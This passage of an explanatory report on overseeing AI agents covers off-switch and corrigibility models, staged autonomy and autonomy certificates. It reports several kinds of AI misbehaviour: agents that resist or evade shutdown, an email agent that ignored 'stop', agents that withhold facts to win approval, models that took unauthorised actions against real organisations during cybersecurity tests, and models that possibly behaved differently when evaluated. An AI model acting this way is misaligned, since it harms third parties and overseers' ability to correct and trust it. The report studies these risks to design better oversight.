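| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews could still have helped. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews. But they couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule, so their changes introduced more errors than they fixed.

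The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI, casts some doubt on the gain from pairing a person with an AI when the person is better at the task. Pairs beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger. Pairs also did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

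People may also defer badly because they don't learn whether they or the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 gave participants the correct answers as they went along. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, human–AI pairs did about 0.3 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, pairs did about 0.3 standard deviations better, although that gain could be due to chance. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so feedback may not have caused the difference.

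Experts can also keep to their own judgement when the AI's is better. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) with and without an AI's advice. Half the scans showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve, and the AI identified all 100 of them.

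| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| All severe cases found | 79.4% | 83.8% |
| Cases with high pressure across the valve | 94.0% | 97.4% |
| Cases with low pressure, which are harder to recognise | 66.4% | 71.7% |
| Average reading time | 6.0 minutes | 4.5 minutes |

The cardiologists read faster with the AI, but their improvement in finding cases could be due to chance. None of them consistently followed its advice.

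This doesn't mean the AI should have had the last word. It also flagged 18 of the 100 patients without severe disease, all of whom had a moderate narrowing and signs of heart damage. The published figures imply that the cardiologists wrongly diagnosed severe disease in only about six or seven of the 100. The AI's perfect score is also less surprising because it works from the kind of measurements that define the disease. The researchers had developed the AI they were testing. But if a flag leads to further tests and not directly to surgery, missing 16 severe cases in 100 is probably worse than raising 11 extra false alarms. A hospital could leave the final decision to the cardiologist but require a second opinion whenever she rejects the AI's warning.

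### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The agent is considering one action. It can act at once without asking the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to allow it.

If the person never makes mistakes, the agent never does worse by waiting for her decision than by acting immediately or shutting itself off. She allows the action if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. The agent also learns something about what she wants from her decision, but would learn nothing about it if lightning shut it down. So the agent has no reason to disable its off switch, even if it is very confident that the action is good.

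The answer changes when she can be wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10 points and a bad one costs 20. Let *e* be the person's error rate, the chance that she stops a good action or allows a bad one. If the action has a 60% chance of being good, acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

which is above zero as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. The more confident the agent is, the more reliable she has to be:

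| Chance the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defer if her error rate is below |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12e | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

An agent that is 90% sure an action is good would be wrong one time in ten if it acted alone. It should still defer to someone who is wrong 17% of the time, because a bad action loses twice as much as a good one gains, and most of that person's mistakes would only block good actions. If a bad action lost 10 points, the same amount a good one gains, the agent should defer only to someone who was wrong less than 10% of the time. An agent can therefore have good reason to defer to a person who judges less well than it does, but mainly when acting wrongly is worse than failing to act.

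Using a single error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make more mistakes when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any pattern of beliefs and human error. Real reviewers often make one kind of mistake far more than the other. Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, while users reject 3% of permission prompts. With those rates and a 60% chance that the action is good, deferring is worth about −1.1, which is better than acting without asking but worse than doing nothing. An agent with such a reviewer should therefore drop the action instead of asking about it.

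Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and she doesn't know when it should stop. They also warn that developers can't solve the problem of an overconfident agent, which is hard to correct, just by making it very unsure of itself. It would then rarely do anything useful.

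The game leaves out some reasons an agent might not defer. It assumes that the agent can learn what the person wants only from her. An agent with another source might do better by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent might not value learning at all, or might not be certain that the person's decision would reveal what she really prefers.

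### When each knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent does. That is unlikely to be true of an agent that has just read a thousand files. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user asks an agent to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows which version its code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

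| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks permission but can't say which code it has. The user does best by agreeing only if her computer runs version 2.0, which earns them 1 point on average. They average 1.75 points if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, which could crash the computer. So an agent can do better by sometimes bypassing the user, even if it shares her goals and she never reasons badly.

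If the agent can tell her which code it has, she can approve exactly the two combinations that work, for an average of 2 points. Letting her make every decision then loses nothing. Garber and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the agent can pass on everything it has observed and the person is rational. Their result is a strong argument for permission prompts that show what an action will do, since an agent may know more than its user only because it hasn't told her enough.

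However, Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person more information, or letting the person and the agent exchange a limited amount, made it best for the agent to defer less often. They also show that an agent that knows everything the person knows has no need to defer. An agent might know that much when judging whether a program will run, but this is much less likely when it is judging what its user wants, because users usually know things about their own wishes that they have never told it.

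### Obedience and mistaken confidence

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compared two agents that receive a series of orders from a person who sometimes gives the wrong one. The first agent follows every order. The second treats the orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever it estimates is best for her. They proved that, if the second agent's model of her is correct, it does at least as well as the obedient one, and better if she isn't perfectly rational. It can do better only by sometimes disobeying, so requiring complete obedience would remove that advantage.

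This result depends on the agent having a correct model of what the person cares about. Suppose an agent books flights for someone and assumes that she cares only about price and travel time. She keeps ordering slower, more expensive flights because she gets ill on small planes. The agent has no way to represent that preference, so it treats her orders as mistakes and corrects them. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, agents that left out something the person cared about obeyed too rarely and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Agents that also considered irrelevant things obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than blindly obedient ones.

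Milli and colleagues therefore suggest a trial period in which the agent obeys its first orders while checking whether they fit its model. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something, and the agent should keep obeying. In the long run, the researchers want agents to decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they want agents to err toward obedience until the agents' models are reliable.

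Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that an agent can pass such a test and still be wrong. Suppose a programming mistake makes it treat two different orders as the same one. It will predict the person's orders perfectly and then carry out the wrong one every time, so if the order it fails to carry out is to shut down, it will never shut down.

Carey also describes an agent with a 10% chance of a sign error in its goals, which would make it value something the person wants to avoid. In half of the cases with the error, it does something that loses her 50 points, an average loss of 2.5 points over all cases. She can never gain more than 2 points, so she would be better off without the agent. An off switch doesn't help if the agent decides whether to obey it, because the faulty agent calculates that carrying on is best. If the designers program it to shut down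 on command, whatever its calculations, the person can gain 0.9 points on average.

Even then, the faulty agent may find a way to avoid situations where she can use the switch. Carey therefore wants a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the agent is badly wrong. Carey also wants the agent to have no incentive to remove the module. The email agent that ignored its user's "stop" shows why these safeguards matter even for an agent with no hidden aims.

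An agent is corrigible if it cooperates when its developers try to correct it. According to *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), such an agent at least tolerates attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive its programmers. It also repairs its safety measures when they break, or reports the problem, and makes sure any agents it creates are corrigible too.

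Soares and colleagues argue that uncertainty about goals isn't enough to make an agent defer. They imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to find out what satisfies them. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and is willing to learn. But it has no doubt about the goal itself, so it has no reason to let anyone turn it off to stop it drugging people.

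Rewarding an agent for shutting down can also go wrong, because the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the shutdown button if the reward is too small, and by getting them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming, if the reward is too large. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. *Human Control* (2023) later formally defined one kind of corrigibility and proved that an agent that meets the definition shuts down when it should, leaves people their autonomy and avoids harming its user. Developers can aim for that definition, but they still have to show that a real agent meets it.

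### What an accurate agent may still not decide

Apart from the legal reasons for human decisions, there are three main arguments for deferring to someone who is less accurate than the agent.

One reason to defer to a person who judges less well is that many decisions depend on what the person values as well as on facts. An AI may recognise a narrowed heart valve better than a cardiologist, but it can't settle whether an 88-year-old patient should accept the risks of surgery for a chance of a longer life. If she would rather avoid the operation, she isn't making an error that a better judge would correct. This argument supports deferring to her about her own goals, but not about every step towards them. It is also weaker when someone else bears the consequences. For example, a manager's preferences don't entitle her to have an agent delete records that customers need.

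The argument from irreversibility depends on how much harm an action could do. In the off-switch example, an agent that is 99% sure its action is good should defer only to someone who is wrong less than 2% of the time. If a bad action costs 200 points instead of 20, that limit rises to 17%. An agent that waits when it should have acted can often act later, but it can't restore a file after deleting the only copy. Delay can also do permanent harm, as when a car waits for approval before braking, so irreversibility doesn't always favor deferring.

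Finally, the agent may judge less well than it seems to. Suppose it reports 99% confidence in actions that are good only 90% of the time, and its user is wrong 5% of the time. By its own figures, it should act alone. But acting is actually worth 7 points and deferring 8.45, so acting alone loses 1.45 points per action. If the 99% figure is right, deferring loses only about 0.3 points. On these numbers, the agent should defer unless there is at least an 83% chance that its confidence is justified. The agent can't settle this by saying it is sure, because an overconfident agent would say the same.

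This last argument weakens as evidence of the agent's reliability builds up, but the argument from values does not, because a long record of accurate predictions wouldn't give an agent the right to choose its user's goals.

These arguments support two kinds of deference. Asking before each action takes a lot of time, and is worthwhile only if the person's answers are good enough. Obeying an instruction to stop usually causes much less delay, because the agent can keep working until the person intervenes. The off-switch game combines the two, since its agent can only wait for permission or bypass the person. A real agent can work for hours without asking permission and still let people switch it off.

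So it makes sense for a capable agent to ask less often than a weak one, but not to resist being stopped. There are exceptions. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car shouldn't let a child accidentally switch it to manual driving. But developers can deal with many such cases by limiting who can give the command and making sure the machine stops safely. That is less risky than letting the agent judge whether each command to stop is wise.

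### The right to decide and real control

A company can give a person the right to make a final decision without giving her much influence over it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a boss can overrule a subordinate's proposals. If she knows enough about the options, she chooses the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves the subordinate's proposal because she might replace it with something worse, so the subordinate has real authority even though she keeps the right to decide.

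In this model, approving a proposal without checking it is a sensible response to ignorance. It also becomes more sensible as the subordinate improves. Let *B* be what the best option is worth to the boss, *s* the chance that the subordinate has found a proposal to make, and *α* the share of *B* that she can expect from it. The most she can gain by informing herself is

B × (1 − s × α)

Suppose the best option is worth $1,000 to a manager, and studying the options would cost $120 of her time. If an agent finds a proposal half the time, and its proposals are worth 80% of the best option on average, she can gain up to $600 by studying the options herself, so she does. If both figures rise to 95%, she can gain only about $98, which is less than her time costs. It then makes sense for her to approve whatever the agent proposes, and she loses real control even though nobody decided to take it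 away.

She may be better off as a result, as long as the agent's aims stay close to hers. If their aims diverge, she can no longer notice, because she has stopped learning about the options. Aghion and Tirole also found that a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his boss's can gain by withholding information from her, since she would overrule him more often if she were better informed. Similarly, an AI agent whose training rewards approval may do better by leaving out facts that would lead to a refusal.

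In the model, a subordinate also gains real authority when the boss has too many people to supervise or too little time to decide. Both conditions are common when people oversee agents. But Aghion and Tirole also describe bosses who build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, and who let smaller decisions stand even when they would have chosen differently.

The online shop's manager could do the same by letting the agent match duplicate records and deciding herself which customers the shop may delete. She would give up formal authority over thousands of merges that she was approving only as a formality. This would give her time to learn about the few decisions that depend on the shop's goals, and to overrule the agent when it gets them wrong.

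## How should oversight change as evidence accumulates?

The online shop's manager should hand over thousands of merges only if she has good reason to think the agent will get them right. A month without reported problems isn't enough if nobody looked closely at the work. Staged autonomy means letting an agent do more on its own in steps, each conditional on evidence from the step before. In Utah's prescription pilot, for example, physicians are due to move from checking every renewal in advance to checking a sample. It also has to be possible to narrow an agent's permissions, because a permission that was reasonable last year may not be reasonable now.

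### Widening one permission at a time

The shop first writes a statement of what the agent may and may not do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a bank's coding agent, which may read code, run tests and propose changes to certain internal systems, but may not merge those changes, deploy them, alter access controls or read passwords and keys. The statement lapses after a month, or sooner if the model, the tools or the controls change. The shop's version might let the agent merge customer records but not delete accounts, email customers or open the payments table.

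The agent then works under full review, with a person checking every merge before it takes effect. The shop measures the agent and the reviewer separately, because otherwise it might think the agent is reliable when the reviewer is just missing its errors, and loosen its controls. To measure the agent, someone who knows the customers slowly checks a random sample of its proposals without seeing the reviewer's decisions. To measure the reviewer, the shop plants wrong merges and counts how many she stops.

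If both results are good enough, the shop widens one permission. It might let the agent merge records that share a name, an email address and a postal address, while every other merge still goes to the manager. If the shop also let the agent delete inactive accounts in the same week and complaints rose, it would struggle to tell which change had caused the rise.

The shop could sensibly order these steps by how reversible the agent's actions are. Hsu and colleagues rank twelve kinds of action, starting with reading and analysing, then drafting and updating internal records, and ending with moving money, changing access rights and creating further agents. They point out that, judged by actions alone, an unsupervised agent that can only read is less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval. So the shop should grant autonomy separately for each kind of action, as the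 agent earns it.

Before each step, the shop decides what result would reverse it. Afterward, someone keeps checking a random sample of what the agent now does alone.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose the shop checks *n* merges and finds none wrong. The agent's true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is *p* and the errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct merges in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the rate at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time, which is roughly

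p = 3/n

| Cases checked, none wrong | The error rate could still plausibly be as high as |
|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A company that wants to claim fewer than 1 error in 10,000 needs about 30,000 error-free cases. If it finds one error, it needs about 47,000 cases in total.

This assumes that whoever checks the cases notices every error. If the checker catches only a share *c* of them, the company needs about 3/(p·c) clean cases. Supporting the claim of 1 error in 10,000 cases then takes about 45,000 clean cases if the checker catches 67% of errors, and about 220,000 at the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught.

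An agent's errors are often not independent. A shop's agent might decide once that people with the same surname and address are the same customer, then merge 3,000 pairs of records on that basis. Those merges are closer to one decision than to 3,000, and they could all be right by luck if the shop's customers include few families. The shop learns more about the agent's reliability from a few merges in each of many separate jobs than from thousands in one job.

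Reviewers need to be tested on a sample of their own. If the manager catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her measured catch rate is 80%, but her true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. If she caught 400 of 500, the range would narrow to between 76% and 83%. The shop should use the lower end of the range when deciding how far to rely on her.

If the shop plants one error in every 100 merges, the manager has to review 5,000 merges to collect even 50 results. Planting errors more often would be faster, but it would make her look better at catching them than she is, since errors are easier to catch when they are frequent. A company with many reviewers can pool their results, but a good average can hide one person who approves everything.

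### Deciding in advance when to step back

Suppose the shop accepts an error rate of 0.1% for the merges the agent does alone. Each week the shop checks 500 of them, carefully enough to notice every error, and it brings back full review if it finds three or more errors in that week's sample.

| Agent's true error rate | Chance of triggering full review in a given week |
|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | About 1% |
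| 0.3% | 19% |
| 1% | 88% |

This rule rarely interrupts an agent that performs as expected. It usually responds within a week if the agent gets ten times worse, but takes about five weeks on average if the agent gets three times worse. The shop could shorten the delay by checking more merges or by adding up errors over several weeks.

Before an organization expands an AI agent's permissions, it should decide how many errors would make it reverse that decision, because people can find a reason to excuse each error once it has happened. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on finishing by Friday will find it easy to believe that the third error was a special case.

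Some events are serious enough that a single occurrence triggers a return to full review. Hsu and colleagues use the term "floors" for conditions that must hold however good the agent's average is. For an agent that investigates suspected financial crime, one floor is that it must never invent a fact in a report. The shop might also return to full review if the agent tries to open the payments table, if the shop loses data it can't restore, or if the manager's catch rate falls below 60%.

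The shop also has to remain able to tighten oversight again. If it has reassigned everyone who used to review merges, or if they have forgotten how, changing a setting won't restore full review. Pausing the agent may then be the only safe response, so the shop should know how long it could manage without the agent.

### When old evidence stops counting

The 3/n rule applies only to cases like those in the sample. A new model may make fewer mistakes than the old one but different ones, perhaps of a kind the reviewer has never seen. A new tool or type of task can present the agent with actions it couldn't take before, and a clean record is no evidence of how it will handle them. For example, after 30,000 correct merges, the shop still knows little about which customer records the agent would delete.

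Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) describes how differently successive models can behave. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. A misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet, though the models had been told they had no internet access. When signs appeared that the targets were real, the oldest model recognised this and carried on. A newer one recognised it but then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The newest stopped on its own, though later than Anthropic would have liked. With one case per model, the differences may be partly due to circumstances, but nobody could safely have predicted one model's behaviour from another's.

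Old evidence can still be useful after a change. Hsu and colleagues distinguish changes that invalidate a claim about an agent, changes that call for a partial retest and changes that don't affect the claim. Just as a screening programme can test new software on old mammograms, the shop could test each new model on last year's database before using it on the live one.

Without these shortcuts, many companies would never collect enough evidence. An agent that performs 10,000 actions a week produces 30,000 cases in three weeks, but one that performs 100 a day needs 300 days, and by then its developer will probably have replaced the model.

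### Why a clean record can't rule out a rare catastrophe

Anthropic's three incidents amount to about 1 in 47,000 runs. The misconfiguration contributed, so this is a failure rate for the whole test arrangement and not only for the models. At that rate, a company that had examined 30,000 runs would have had about a 53% chance of finding no incidents. A one-in-a-million failure would be far harder to find, since showing that the rate is below that takes about three million clean cases.

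Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the possible harm. After 30,000 cases without an error, the error rate could still be 1 in 10,000. If the worst error costs $50, the expected loss is at most half a cent per action, and a shop can reasonably stop reviewing each one. If the worst error costs $10 million, the expected loss could reach $1,000 per action. No realistic number of further error-free cases would make that acceptable, so a company has to reduce the harm itself, for instance with a spending limit, a backup or a sandbox.

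### Permission for a task, not for an agent

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) shows how much the success rates of one company's agents can vary between tasks. In October the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded without help 79% of the time at monitoring whether a model's training was going to plan, 35% at launching training runs, and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds some broader categories, from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

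A single permission based on the 46% average would be too strict for monitoring and too loose for serving code. In 100 attempts at each task, the agents would fail about 21 times at monitoring and about 75 times at serving code.

OpenAI's success rates would have to be combined with estimates of harm before they could justify either permission. Code that fails its tests may do no harm, because nobody will use it. An agent that overlooks a failing training run may waste a lot of expensive computing time before anyone notices. Monitoring could therefore need more checking than its 79% success rate suggests, and the serving code could need less checking of each attempt as long as someone reviews the final version.

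The rates also apply only to work that researchers chose to hand over. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement since March. If researchers give the agents the monitoring jobs that look easy, the 79% may not hold once the agents do all the monitoring. Widening a permission generally carries this risk, because the new cases are usually the ones people had been keeping for themselves.

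Old evidence can also make a company too cautious. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March and had doubled by October. A team that rejected an agent after testing it in spring would by autumn have been doing work it could have delegated.

### How a permission outlasted its evidence

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to find out what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused the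 change. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and acknowledges that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models became more capable. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models hadn't clearly needed the instruction. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. It had not set up live monitoring of the test. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

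A short period of close review would probably have revealed the problem. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and the published figures imply that these occurred in 9 of its 43 runs. At that rate of about one in five, ten closely watched runs would have about a 90% chance of including at least one such action. This estimate is rough because most of the actions belonged to one connected line of activity, but it suggests that supervising a few dozen runs with each new model can catch a large change in behaviour, though not a rare one.

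Besides the internet access, faulty instructions contributed in some runs by leading the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where the instructions were correct.

The maintainer's refusal was a success for human review, but AISI hadn't planned on it. The maintainer wasn't part of the test and was just checking a proposed change to the project. AISI notes that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

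AISI now requires someone to justify giving a test internet access, which used to be the default for this kind of test. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions as they happen. In a follow-up that October, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm even when models behave unexpectedly.

The technology site XenoSpectrum (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why. The models may have been trained better, or they may have noticed they were being evaluated, in which case good test results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real work. A company can partly guard against this by also sampling an agent's ordinary work, where nothing distinguishes the sampled actions from the rest.

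### Certificates that expire

AISI's new rule makes a permission lapse unless somebody defends it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose something similar for agents in general. They define five levels of autonomy by what is left for the user to do:

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help |
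| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with only an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy independently of its abilities. They can have a very capable agent consult its user at every turn, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. At least one later scheme for classifying companies' own agents by risk, *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), has adopted the five levels, with stricter controls at the higher ones.

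An autonomy certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent, with evidence that it stays at or below that level, to an outside body, which would run its own private tests. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though a minor change might get a quicker review. If AISI's internet access had depended on such a certificate, a new model would have automatically triggered a review of that access.

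Feng and colleagues suggest finding a suitable level of autonomy by running the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adding more user involvement each round until it succeeds often enough. This would show how much help the agent needs, but not what it does when it fails. An agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone would pass a 95% threshold even if it deleted a database in the other 5%. Feng and colleagues present an autonomy certificate as one part of a wider safety argument, since it shows only how much an agent involves its user.

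### Checking whether approval is real

A certificate for level 4 means little if the user approves everything without reading it. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. They also say that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky may be about as dangerous as one that needs none.

Hsu and colleagues make this point part of their classification. Their proposed Agent Reliability Profile records a claim about one agent as one institution has set it up, because the same product can be harmless with read-only access and dangerous with the power to move money. One of their autonomy tiers requires a person to approve every important action. To place an agent in this tier, the institution needs logs showing that reviewers take time over their decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the logs show reflexive approval, then regardless of the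 software's settings, the agent moves to the next tier up, where it handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is unsure or meets a defined hazard.

Reclassifying an agent changes which safeguards the institution has to show, though it doesn't stop the agent doing harm. If the shop's manager approves every merge in two seconds, the shop can no longer count her approval as a control. It could give her fewer merges and more time, or accept that the agent is working alone and add software limits, such as a cap on merges per hour and a tested way to undo them. Hsu and colleagues suggest that an agent with no human approval and well-tested limits may be safer than one that depends on an unreliable person to step in.

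The logs are an imperfect test of real approval, since reviewers can fake long reviews and a low rejection rate may only mean that the agent is good. Planted errors are a harder test to fake. Hsu and colleagues also recommend them, with the software blocking each planted action before it can take effect. They acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns in the logs indicate careful review, or whether performance on planted errors predicts how reviewers handle unusual real cases. They also want protections for workers, since an employer could use the results to punish people for a badly designed job.

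A profile's evidence gets one of three grades, depending on whether the institution describes its own controls, tests them itself, or has a qualified outsider test them. If parts of the claim have different grades, the lowest becomes the headline grade, so thorough tests of an agent's access rights can't make up for untested human approval. The proposal is a working draft for financial firms, and its trial plan starts by checking whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words.

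### Should the last step be full autonomy?

Staged autonomy can give agents with clean records more freedom without aiming to remove every limit. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against building systems that can write and run their own code beyond constraints that people have set. They examined how values such as safety, privacy and efficiency fare as agents gain autonomy, and concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control. They found benefits from some autonomy but no clear benefit from removing human control altogether.

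Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The comparison worked because the other systems provided independent evidence, which the Patriot crew that shot down a British jet in 2003 largely lacked. The example supports keeping people in control where they have a way to find out when the machine is wrong.

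Mitchell and colleagues reason from product descriptions and earlier research, and don't measure how often agents at different levels cause harm. Their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy also needs qualifying, because human intervention can make results worse. Feng and colleagues mention this as one reason to build a level 5 agent, along with cases where the agent works in a closed environment and can't affect anything outside it. Mitchell and colleagues wouldn't count such an agent as fully autonomous, since it still operates within constraints, so the two papers disagree less than their titles and levels suggest.

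The difficulty of estimating the chance of rare events strengthens the case against removing every constraint on an agent. Without any limits, there is no ceiling on the harm an agent could do, and no feasible number of clean cases can show that the chance of a catastrophe is low enough. A long clean record can justify ending the review of individual actions, but removing the limits on what the agent can access is a much bigger step.

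Anthropic worries that people may give agents too little autonomy. In its 2026 study of how people use agents, it concluded that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were placing more trust in abilities the models already had. Anthropic also cited an estimate by the AI evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate.

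Anthropic concedes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. METR's five hours is the time a person would need to do the task, not how long the model runs, and its tests had no real-world consequences. A 50% success rate would be too low for most unsupervised work. The length of an uninterrupted session doesn't show whether the result was right. The evidence makes it plausible that people interrupt agents more than they need to on some tasks, but it doesn't show which tasks or that less oversight would be safe.

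Anthropic's claim is mostly about everyday work, while Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with agents that no longer have any limits, so both could be right. A company could test the overhang on its own work, without going near full autonomy, by letting an agent run without approvals on a random half of its reversible tasks. All the tasks would use the same sandbox, and someone who doesn't know which ones ran without approvals would check the results.
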